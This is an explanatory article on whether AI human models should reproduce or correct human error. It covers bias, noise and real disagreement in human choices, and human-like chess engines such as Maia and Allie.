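# When an AI System Should Reproduce Human Error and When It Should Correct It

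## Faithful imitation, idealization and the kinds of human error

Human modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with predicting or reproducing what people do. A *human model* is the part of an AI system, or sometimes the whole system, that does this. A driving program needs one to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and a company may use one to simulate a customer when it tests a chatbot. The term is sometimes used in AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* applies it to systems that learn from people's stated preferences, actions or approval, and to systems that imitate human thinking for other purposes. People are inconsistent and make mistakes, so anyone who builds a human model has to decide whether it should reproduce those mistakes.

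### One chess position, three models

Suppose that a thousand chess players of the same strength have all reached the same position. Six hundred of them play move A, which is good. Three hundred play B, which is weaker, and a hundred play C, a blunder. (Chess players use that word for any serious mistake; one common test is whether the move costs at least ten percentage points of the player's chance of winning.)

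A programmer could use these records to build a model that plays A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. It would make the same mistakes as the players, and as often. The programmer could also build a model that plays A every time. Or the programmer could ignore the records and install a chess engine, a program that searches for the strongest move. The engine may play A, or it may play a move D that none of the thousand players chose.

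Keeping the 60/30/10 split is *faithful imitation* because the model matches what people do, including how often they err and how much they vary. Always playing A and playing the engine's move are both forms of *idealization*, which replaces what people do with what they would do if they made fewer mistakes or none. The two use different standards. The always-A model follows the choice most players made, while the engine's standard is winning. If most players had fallen into the same trap, a model that followed the majority would fall into it every time.

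Most chess programs are built to find the best move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia to predict the move a person of a given skill level will play. Social scientists draw the same distinction between normative accounts of how people should act and descriptive accounts of how they do act. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws it between "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, and "human-like" ones, which also share people's errors, their uncertainty and the spread of their answers. For example, a program that solves as many mathematics problems as a student, but by methods no student would use, is human-level but not human-like.

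### How a program learns to copy people

All three chess models are *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A policy that always does the same thing in a given position gives one action a probability of 1. The simplest way to learn a policy from people is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a program to predict the actions that people took. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy, choosing a measure of the gap between its actions and the demonstrator's, and adjusting the policy to shrink that gap.

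A usual measure is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to whatever the person did. For the chess position, that average is

$$0.6 \ln p_A + 0.3 \ln p_B + 0.1 \ln p_C$$

and training tries to make it as large as possible. The largest value, about −0.90, comes when the three probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that puts 98% on A and 1% on each of the others scores about −1.85, because it pays heavily for the four hundred occasions on which a player did something else. A policy that rules B out altogether scores minus infinity. So behaviour cloning, given enough data and a flexible enough program, tends towards faithful imitation. No single record in the data contains the split. Each one shows a player making one move, and the proportions emerge only over many records.

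Much of the literature on behaviour cloning is about imitating experts, so it does not discuss copied mistakes at length. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. If that were true, faithful imitation and idealization would produce the same behaviour. But ordinary chess players do not play optimally, and a model trained to imitate them learns their blunders along with their skill. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that an imitator is not generally expected to outperform the person it copies. They also describe methods that combine imitation with correction, relying less on the demonstrations where these seem unreliable.

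### Why people choose differently

The split shows that the players chose differently, but not why. Three possible reasons matter here, and an everyday example distinguishes them. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony, Sibony imagines several people guessing how long it will take to redo a kitchen.

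Nearly all of them will guess too low. A mistake that goes in the same direction each time is called *systematic error*, or bias. Asking more people does not help, because averaging ten optimistic guesses still gives an optimistic result.

The guesses will also scatter. Somebody might say five weeks on Monday and seven on Friday, having learned nothing in between. This unwanted scatter from one occasion to the next is called *random error*, or noise, and it does average out over repeated guesses. It can be large. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave estimates that differed by 71% on average.

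Suppose two households are planning new kitchens. One allows a month because it wants plain cupboards. The other allows three because it wants hand-laid tiles and has somewhere else to cook in the meantime. This is a *real difference*, which reflects people's values, knowledge or circumstances, and neither household has made a mistake. Averaging their plans would produce one that suits neither. This is why Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise. Two doctors who give one patient different diagnoses cannot both be right, but in many other matters there is no reason to want agreement.

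The same distinction applies to the data that companies use to train language models. Annotators compare two answers to a question and mark the better one, and they often disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) counts a misclick or a misread instruction as an error. But an annotator who values brevity and another who values warmth can rank the same pair in opposite orders without either making an error. The paper cites an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. If that holds more widely, developers who treat all disagreement as noise will mostly remove differences of opinion rather than errors.

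A statistic on how often chess players choose each move in a position can combine several reasons for not playing the strongest move, A. One player makes move C because the mouse slipped. Another makes it because it wins a pawn, and players of that strength habitually take pawns without checking the reply. A third chooses B because a draw is enough to win the tournament and B is the safe way to get one, so B is weaker only by a measure this player was not using. A faithful model reproduces the slips, the greedy captures and the cautious choices in their observed proportions, while an idealizing model that always plays A removes the caution along with the mistakes.

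### Boltzmann choice and temperature

Many human models rest on a simple idea about imperfection: people pick better options more often than worse ones, and they slip more readily when the options are close. The standard formula for this is *Boltzmann choice*, in which the probability of choosing option *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}}$$

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the value of option *i* to the person, and the denominator sums over all the options so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

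Suppose a person is choosing between two cafés, one worth 2 to them and the other worth 1. With β = 1, the probability that they choose the better café is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 73%. With β = 3, it rises to about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the two values multiplied by β. A gap of 1 with β = 1 therefore gives the same 73% as a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, so a careful person with a weak preference will choose the better café as often as a careless person with a stronger one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, for this reason, nobody can estimate β from choices without some separate knowledge of the values.

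*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula by considering a person who settles for a result that is good enough on average. The paper shows that Boltzmann choice spreads the person's choices as evenly as possible while still reaching that average, and in that sense adds no further assumptions about the person.

However, Boltzmann choice implies that the best option is always the most probable choice, as long as β is positive. This suits random error but fits systematic error badly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a famous example from psychology. People read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and most of them judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, because every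 feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the correct answer has the higher value, Boltzmann choice predicts that most people will give it, but most do not.

The chess position raises the same problem. If the values come from the engine, which rates D highest, the formula predicts that D will be the most common move, though none of the thousand players found it. We can always choose values afterwards to fit the players' moves. With β = 1, values of 1.79 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C reproduce the 60/30/10 split, but they only restate the data. The formula may still be useful where it is strictly wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that Boltzmann choice with a β learned from data can approximate many known biases closely enough to improve a system's estimate of what people want.

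*Temperature* is a related setting that a builder applies to a policy after training. Raising it makes the policy's probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely action until, near zero, the policy takes only that action. A low enough temperature therefore turns the 60/30/10 model into the always-A model, but no temperature will make D the most likely action.

### Ratings

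The phrase "players of the same strength" depends on a rating system. The best known is the *Elo* system, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Each player has a number that goes up after a win and down after a loss, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. The gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will fare against each other. If player 1 has rating *R*₁ and player 2 has rating *R*₂, player 1's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

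$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. This is the two-option Boltzmann formula again, with ratings in place of values and a different scale.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a program that correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves in a standard test set of human games. The paper gives chess ratings as ranging from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Ratings are comparable only among people who play in the same pool. Lichess, the free chess site that supplied the games for Maia and Maia-3, uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2, and its average rating was 1525 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote. Because a rating summarizes results, two players rated 1500 may have lost their games through quite different mistakes.

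### The jobs a human model may have

A human model can be used to predict what people will do, for example to help a car anticipate a pedestrian or a chess site flag positions where players of a certain strength tend to make mistakes. It can also be people's opponent or partner. Ying and colleagues argue that people can more easily anticipate, and so coordinate with, a partner that reasons and acts in human ways. A model can also take the place of customers, students or pilot-study volunteers in tests.

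Inferring what people want differs from predicting what they will do, because it starts from their actions and works back to their goals. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call a model that predicts actions from beliefs and goals a forward model, and one that infers beliefs and goals from actions an inverse model. An inverse model has to include a forward model, because inferring a goal from an action requires some idea of how people with that goal tend to act. Even then, the inferred goal may not be what people want on reflection. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from what they approve of when time and information are limited, and most data are about the latter.

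Finally, a model may act on people's behalf. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say one benefit of imitation is that a copied policy can make decisions when the person is absent.

For a forecaster, the hundred players who blundered with C made a tenth of the moves to be predicted. For someone trying to learn what the players wanted, those moves are good evidence unless the mouse slipped, in which case they are misleading. The right target may therefore depend on the job, and it may also depend on the subject matter. Ying and colleagues suggest that copying human error patterns could be counterproductive in proving theorems, where there is a correct answer, but that the spread of human answers is the only sensible standard for judgments of humour or moral permissibility.

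There is some experimental evidence that faithful imitation and idealization diverge. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well language models predicted real human decisions before and after the further training that steers them towards answers people approve of. In games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the versions without the further training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games and simple lotteries, where there is no history of dealings to retaliate for or reward, the versions with the further training predicted better.

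## Separating random error, systematic error and real difference

Suppose a hundred people choose between two gambles and sixty take the first. Sixty may always prefer the first while forty always prefer the second, or all hundred may waver, each taking the first six times out of ten. Both cases would produce the same results, but a faithful model would need two stable types of person in one case and a single inconsistent type in the other. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), a paper on testing theories of risky choice, gives both differences between people and inconsistency within each person as reasons why choices vary.

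Asking everyone the same question again separates stable preferences from random choice. People with stable preferences will repeat their answers, while people who choose afresh each time, with a 60% chance of taking the first gamble, will change their answers 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 for switching in each direction).

### Bias and noise in numbers

When there is a true answer, statisticians often measure inaccuracy by *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the guesses and the truth. In the kitchen example, if the work really lasts eight weeks and four people guess four, five, seven and eight weeks, their errors are −4, −3, −1 and 0. The squares of these errors average 6.5.

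The average guess is six weeks, so the bias is −2 and its square is 4. The guesses differ from their own average by −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the squares of these average 2.5. Noise is the square root of that number, about 1.6 weeks. The two parts add up to the whole:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2 \qquad 6.5 = 4 + 2.5$$

This equation holds for any set of guesses and gives a week of noise the same weight as a week of bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein built much of their book *Noise* (2021) on it. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman said he suspected that noise is often the larger problem.

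Calculating the bias requires knowing how long the kitchen took. The noise depends only on the guesses, so an organization can measure it even when no one knows the right answer, though doing so takes many judgments. Kahneman pointed out that we can sometimes recognize bias in a single decision but can see noise only in the statistics.

### Noise between judges and within one judge

Imagine two judges who sentence the same list of offenders. If one gives longer sentences on average, the gap between them is *level noise*. If their averages are equal but one is harder on fraud and the other on burglary, they show *pattern noise*. Some of this lasts, because a judge who dislikes fraudsters this year will probably dislike them next year. The rest is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or a bad mood. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) give the relation between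 the parts of pattern noise, and adding level noise gives the total:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

The term "random error" best fits occasion noise, which is inconsistency within one judge. Level noise and stable pattern noise are lasting differences between judges, and they count as mistakes only where the judges should agree.

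Kahneman told Nesterak that an organization should run a *noise audit* to measure noise. In a noise audit, people who do the same job judge the same case independently. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but the audit found that they varied by about 55%.

Audits of criminal sentencing have usually relied on short descriptions of imaginary crimes, which a busy judge has little reason to read carefully. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett, avoided this problem by using a Polish examination for early-career judges. The 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages about one offender and had 390 minutes to write and justify a sentence. Their results affected their careers. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of the candidates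 gave a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

This is strong evidence of system noise because the case was identical and the candidates had good reason to be careful. However, each candidate sentenced the offender only once, so we cannot tell how many of the severe ones generally favor harsh sentences and how many may have been severe only on that occasion.

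### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question can show whether people answer it consistently. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) analyses an experiment in which people chose between the same 91 pairs of gambles on two occasions. For more than half of the pairs, over 30% of the participants changed their answer, yet the more popular gamble changed in only 4 pairs. A builder who looked only at the group's proportions, which barely moved, could easily mistake inconsistent people for consistent ones.

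People also answer inconsistently when the subject is serious. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some comparisons came up in every session. The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people. Participants in it departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three repeated comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, but 12% to 14% of the time on three that divided the group.

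Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found average rates between 6% and 20% depending on the comparison. These rates measure how often people departed from their usual answer, while the 30% for gambles measures how often two answers from the same person differed. If someone departs from their usual answer 18% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). On the harder kidney cases, people may therefore have been about as inconsistent as with the gambles.

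Experts can be inconsistent too. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that asked surgeons about the same cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

A person's answer may change because they changed their mind, rather than through random error. If people only wavered around a settled view, their answers a week apart would agree as well as their answers a day apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that the models differed more as the gap between sessions grew. So some of the changes lasted. Some participants had come to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have settled on what mattered to them or grown bored, and we can't tell which from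 their choices alone.

### Where the scatter comes from

Occasional slips are the simplest explanation for inconsistency, but they don't seem to fully explain it in the kidney studies. If people knew what they wanted and only pressed the wrong button when their attention lapsed, they should slip about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Participants departed from their usual answer no more than 1% of the time on the easy comparisons, so slips at that rate would explain only about one percentage point of the 12% to 14% on the hard ones. The larger study by Boerstler and colleagues also asked participants to confirm every choice, and they changed it in under 2% of trials.

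*Random utility* theory attributes the scatter to variation in how much a person values each option. Each option has a fixed value plus a random amount that changes each time, and the person picks the option with the higher total. One particular distribution of the random amounts gives Boltzmann choice. The theory predicts more reversals when the fixed values are close. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern when they used each person's other answers to estimate how closely that person valued the two patients. Random utility describes the scatter but doesn't explain where the random amounts come from.

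One possible source is mental sampling. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's Bayesian sampler (2020) is a theory of how people judge probabilities. A person who wonders how likely it is to rain calls a few days to mind, counts the wet ones, and then moves the answer towards 50% to allow for having considered so few. In a simple version, someone who imagines *N* days, of which *S* are wet, gives the answer

$$\frac{S + 1}{N + 2}$$

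If each imagined day has a 90% chance of being wet, the person's answers average 79% with five imagined days, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With fifty imagined days, they average 88%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The scatter and the bias shrink together because both come from using a small sample.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that a person might stop after five samples because thinking takes time and effort, and a rough answer is often good enough. Ho and Griffiths describe this theory, called resource rationality, as maximizing expected utility within the limits set by people's cognitive capacities and the time and effort that computation takes. It is compatible with mental sampling, since a person may take few samples because more would not be worth the effort.

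An experiment could help distinguish these accounts by varying one thing at a time. If errors are slips, they should be equally common whether the options are close or far apart. If people sample, giving them longer to think should reduce both the scatter in their probability judgments and the pull towards 50%. If they are economizing on effort, higher stakes should make them think harder and err less, at least where thinking helps. The experimenter has to set the time limit, because people who choose their own pace spend longest on the questions they find hardest. In both kidney studies, slower answers went with less consistency.

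People may also reverse their choices without making an error, because someone who likes two gambles equally loses nothing by taking one today and the other tomorrow. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) therefore combines each person's choices over five rounds, counts any gambles they alternated between as equally good, and checks whether the combined choices fit a consistent ranking. Adding a small bonus to one of the gambles would provide another check, because an indifferent person should then choose that gamble every time, while someone who cannot work out which gamble is better may keep switching.

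Random and systematic error can also be hard to distinguish. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) discusses a well-known puzzle that began with work by Lichtenstein. Many people choose a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. The experiments in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) made these reversals disappear by making the gambles easier to compare with the prices, so what looks like a plain bias may come from the difficulty of the comparison. If it does, a builder who copies the pattern as a fixed taste will predict badly as soon as someone changes how the choices are presented.

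### How much of the leftover error is random?

Researchers often estimate noise by fitting a theory to people's choices and treating whatever it fails to predict as random. The estimate therefore depends on the theory. If the theory is poor, some of what they count as noise may be a regular habit that a better theory would predict.

Ho and Griffiths describe a large test of this kind by Peterson and colleagues (2021), who used people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also allows for people distorting the probabilities, for instance by treating a 1% chance as if it were larger. Peterson and colleagues trained some neural networks to find the utility and probability curves that best fitted the choices, and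 others that did not have to follow any theory.

Given all the data, an unconstrained network predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory. A model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with much less data. So some of the error each theory left was predictable. But in a 2015 competition with only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning. A builder with too little data to find the pattern can easily overestimate how random the choices are.

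The networks predicted the proportion of people who would choose each gamble, so their success does not show how consistent any one person was.

### Errors in chess endgames

Chess provides a better view of mistakes because we know the right answer for certain in some positions. Computers have calculated the result of perfect play for every position with six or fewer pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses these results to study 24.6 million positions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from tournament games between very strong players. It counts a move as a blunder if the move gives up a certain win or draw. Unlike the test based on winning chances, this definition ignores how hard the opponent would find it to exploit the mistake.

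Their main measure of difficulty was the share of the available moves that are blunders, which they call *blunder potential*. If a player picked moves at random, this would also be the player's chance of blundering. People do much better than that. A simple formula roughly fits the results: if each sound move is *c* times as likely as each blunder, a position with blunder potential *b* produces blunders at the rate

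$$\frac{b}{c - (c-1)b}$$

The best-fitting value of *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. When half of the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. When 90% are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

Difficulty had a surprisingly large effect compared with skill. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased errors more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. The blunder rate changed little until players had about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, then rose sharply. Players who spent longer on a particular move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they were unsure what to do.

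The researchers then trained a program to predict blunders, using a set of positions in which half of the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time using only measures of difficulty, 55% using only players' ratings, and 53% using only the time remaining. Skill still matters. When the researchers held the exact position fixed, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy and time remaining with 54%.

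In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples, the player had a certain win and could do no worse than draw, so there was no strategic reason to give the win away. Random slips are unlikely to produce this pattern, but it might come from a rule of thumb that good players learn and that fails in these positions.

These results point to a risk in imitating people by adding random mistakes to a strong program. The program could make the right number of mistakes overall but fail in positions that people find easy and play perfectly where they usually go wrong.

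### When annotators disagree

Labels for AI training and testing raise the same problem, usually without a perfect answer to check against. Researchers call disagreement between labelers *human label variation* when they want to leave open whether anyone has made a mistake. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", from a test that gave each one a single official label. They asked five online workers per sentence whether it was plausible. The workers were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, split four to one on 497, and three to two on 254.

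If the disagreement came from careless clicking, and each label independently had the same 9% chance of being wrong, about 1,249 sentences would again be unanimous, but only about 134 would split three to two. Nearly twice that many did. The disagreement was concentrated in particular sentences, which suggests that these were ambiguous or difficult.

The choice of label can also change how accurate an AI system appears. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. It scored 95% on the unanimous sentences against both the workers' majority and the official labels. On the sentences where the workers split three to two, it scored 70% against the majority and 76% against the official labels.

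Taking the majority label makes sense when a question has one right answer and the mistakes are mostly independent slips. It does not help when most people make the same mistake, as they do in the Linda problem. The builder then needs an expert or some other way to find the answer. When a question is ambiguous or depends on values, it is better to keep every label and record which annotator gave it, because a majority label makes a three-to-two split look unanimous.

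No worker in this audit labelled the same sentence twice, so even the full spread of labels doesn't show whether a three-to-two split reflects two lasting opinions or five people who could have chosen either label.

### A procedure for sorting the variation

A builder can start by repeating some of the questions, and the kidney studies offer a good design for this. They mixed six repeated comparisons in with dozens of others and changed the order of the information so that participants would be less likely to recognize them. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated comparison twice in every session, and used the same ones across sessions. Changes in answers within a session mostly indicate slips or wavering, while extra changes between sessions may mean that the person's view has changed.

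The next step is to compare how often people disagree with each other with how often they contradict themselves. Suppose two people chosen at random disagree on a question 48% of the time. If a typical person also contradicts their own earlier answer 48% of the time, there is no sign of a lasting difference between people. If a typical person does so only 5% of the time, most of the disagreement is between people with different settled answers.

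If a question has a correct answer, the builder should then check people's settled answers against it. A mistake that most people make repeatedly is systematic error. If there is no correct answer, lasting differences between people may reflect values or knowledge, and the builder has no grounds for calling the minority wrong.

Finally, the builder can show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone may say that one answer was a slip, that both options seemed equally good, or that they have changed their mind. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which four people, while reasoning about some fact about a kidney patient, changed their view of whether it mattered. Others said they needed more information before they could decide.

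Reflection does not always improve a choice. Kahneman mentioned to Nesterak a study of people choosing a poster, in which they might have been happier just picking one than analysing their reasons for liking it. He thought careful analysis was more likely to be worthwhile for a complicated choice, such as a house. For simple tastes, a person's first answer may be the better guide to what they will enjoy.

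## Building a chess engine that makes human mistakes

Once chess programs could beat everyone, playing against them became less fun. Chess sites began to offer weaker versions, usually by limiting how far ahead the program could search. In 2020 Lichess let players choose among eight such versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. Players of most levels could win some games, but many felt that the weakened engines still did not play like humans.

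### Weakening a strong engine

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this impression by measuring *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person played. They took positions from Lichess games between players of similar strength, rated 1100 to 1999, and limited Stockfish to each depth from 1 to 15. Depth is roughly the number of moves the engine looks ahead, counting both sides' moves. The weakened engines matched 33% to 41% of the human moves.

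Every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the versions that searched deeper predicted even weak players better than most of the shallower ones did. The version that best predicted weak players was one they had no hope of beating, so a shallower search did not make the engine play more like them.

Shallow engines and weak players tend to fail in different ways. A shallow engine calculates everything within its search depth and nothing beyond it, while a person may overlook a capture one move away and still follow a plan that takes ten. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) quotes a player rated 1139 who complained that Stockfish made bizarre and even catastrophic moves when set to a suitable level. The player wrote that a novice might miss a double attack but would never give up a queen for no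 reason.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. It begins by moving at random and ends up far stronger than any person, so copies saved during training range from weak to strong. The best of the eight copies they tested matched 46% of human moves. But each copy predicted players of every rating about equally well, so none captured how people at a particular skill level play. One copy, for example, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

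### Maia

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns to predict human moves instead of winning ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games between players in the same band. They trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. They left out the fastest games, and any moves made after a player had less than 30 seconds left, because people in a hurry may move almost at random.

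Each network received the current position and the twelve half-moves (single moves by one player) that led to it. It learned to imitate the players' moves by behaviour cloning, and a second output estimated who would win. To predict a move, the program took the network's most probable choice without looking ahead.

The researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 positions per band, skipping the first ten half-moves of each game because players have often memorized the opening. Each network was most accurate at or near its own band. The one trained on the weakest players peaked at 50.8%, on players rated in the 1200s, and the one trained on the strongest peaked at 52.9%, on its own band. The lowest accuracy, when the network for the strongest band predicted the weakest players' moves, was 46%, equal to Leela's best result.

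The networks for the weakest and strongest bands ranked the same move first in 65% of positions. To the extent that these networks capture how the players choose moves, most of the difference between a weak player and a fairly strong one lies in the other 35%.

Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, although both programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. The researchers trained another network to predict whether a player would blunder, rather than which move the player would make. Half of the moves in the test set were blunders, as in the endgame study. The network was 67.7% accurate when given only the board and 71.7% accurate when also given information such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's evaluation of the position. The position thus contributed far more to the network's accuracy than the extra information did, which fits the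 earlier finding that difficulty predicts endgame errors better than skill.

Predicting the behaviour of a group was easier. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of the players had blundered. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that pooling the decisions reduces noise.

These results date from 2020, and later models have overtaken Maia at predicting moves.

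### One network for every rating

Maia's nine networks are independent of one another, so they may predict that in some position players rated 1300 will find the right move, players rated 1400 will blunder, and players rated 1500 will find the right move. People mostly improve steadily, though stronger players do err more often in a few positions. Erratic predictions would be little help to a chess teacher deciding what a pupil should learn next.

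*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It sorts ratings into eleven categories and learns a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each. These numbers affect which features of the position the network emphasizes. Because the network shares everything else across ratings, what it learns from one group can improve its predictions for another. It can also learn from games between unequal players, which Maia had to leave out, and the researchers included extra games of this kind.

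In about 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2, the probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating. Maia-2's design encourages predictions to change smoothly with rating but doesn't force them to, so it allows for positions in which stronger players do worse.

Averaged over three skill groups, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves. Choosing the best of the three tested Maia networks for each group gives an average of 52.4%, so Maia-2 was less than one percentage point ahead. Its lead over the best single Maia network, which matched 51.39%, overstates the improvement because nobody would use one Maia network for all three groups.

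Accuracy measures only how often a model's top choice matches the move the person played, so Tang and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which depends on the probability the model assigned to that move. A model that spread its probability evenly over four moves, one of them the person's, would have a perplexity of 4. For the 60/30/10 position, even a perfect model would have a perplexity of about 2.5, because players choose different moves there. Maia-2 had a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network. It usually assigned the human move a higher probability than Maia did, and its advantage was greatest on blunders and other errors.

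A single network also lets a researcher change one player's rating while holding everything else fixed. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's first-choice move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses the same technique to study how Maia-2 simulates weaker players.

### Thinking time and resignation

Chess players hesitate over hard decisions, hurry through obvious ones and resign when they are losing badly. Zhang and colleagues built Allie to reproduce these habits as well as players' moves. Allie predicts each move from all the moves before it, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. The researchers trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game.

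Allie has three outputs. The first gives the probability of each possible next move and of resignation. The second predicts how many seconds a person would think, and the third estimates who will win. Allie learned to make this last estimate entirely from the results of human games, not from an engine's evaluations.

Without search, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves. Maia matched 51.6% on the same positions, using whichever of its networks was closest to the players' rating. Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of about 0.70 with the real ones but tended to be too short. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

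### Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues returned to a design based on the board. Maia-3 processes the 64 squares in parallel and learns which squares affect one another in each position. For example, a rook on an open file may affect a square at the far end of the board more than the one diagonally next to it.

For the players' strength, Maia-3 uses a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced with Allie. The network learns one embedding for a very weak player and another for a very strong one, and blends them to represent everyone in between. For a player rated *k*, the blend is

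$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

A player rated 1500 therefore gets a blend of 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one, and a player rated 1510 gets almost the same blend. Maia-2 instead uses rating categories, which put players rated 1499 and 1501 in separate groups and everyone from 2000 upwards in one. Maia-3 attaches both players' blends to every square, and the later layers of the network determine how strength changes the prediction.

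Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plan or weakness, so they may well help predict the next move, even though the rules of chess hardly ever make the best move depend on them. In a small version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), adding these seven positions raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 54.0% to 55.4%. Using 31 previous positions gave no further improvement. The history helped most in predicting weaker players' moves.

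The full version of Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and matches 57.1% of human moves. On the same test positions, Allie matches 55.9% with 355 million parameters and search. Maia-3 improves most on very strong players' moves, where it beats earlier models without search by up to five percentage points. Monroe and colleagues think that weaker players' moves are too inconsistent to leave much room for improvement.

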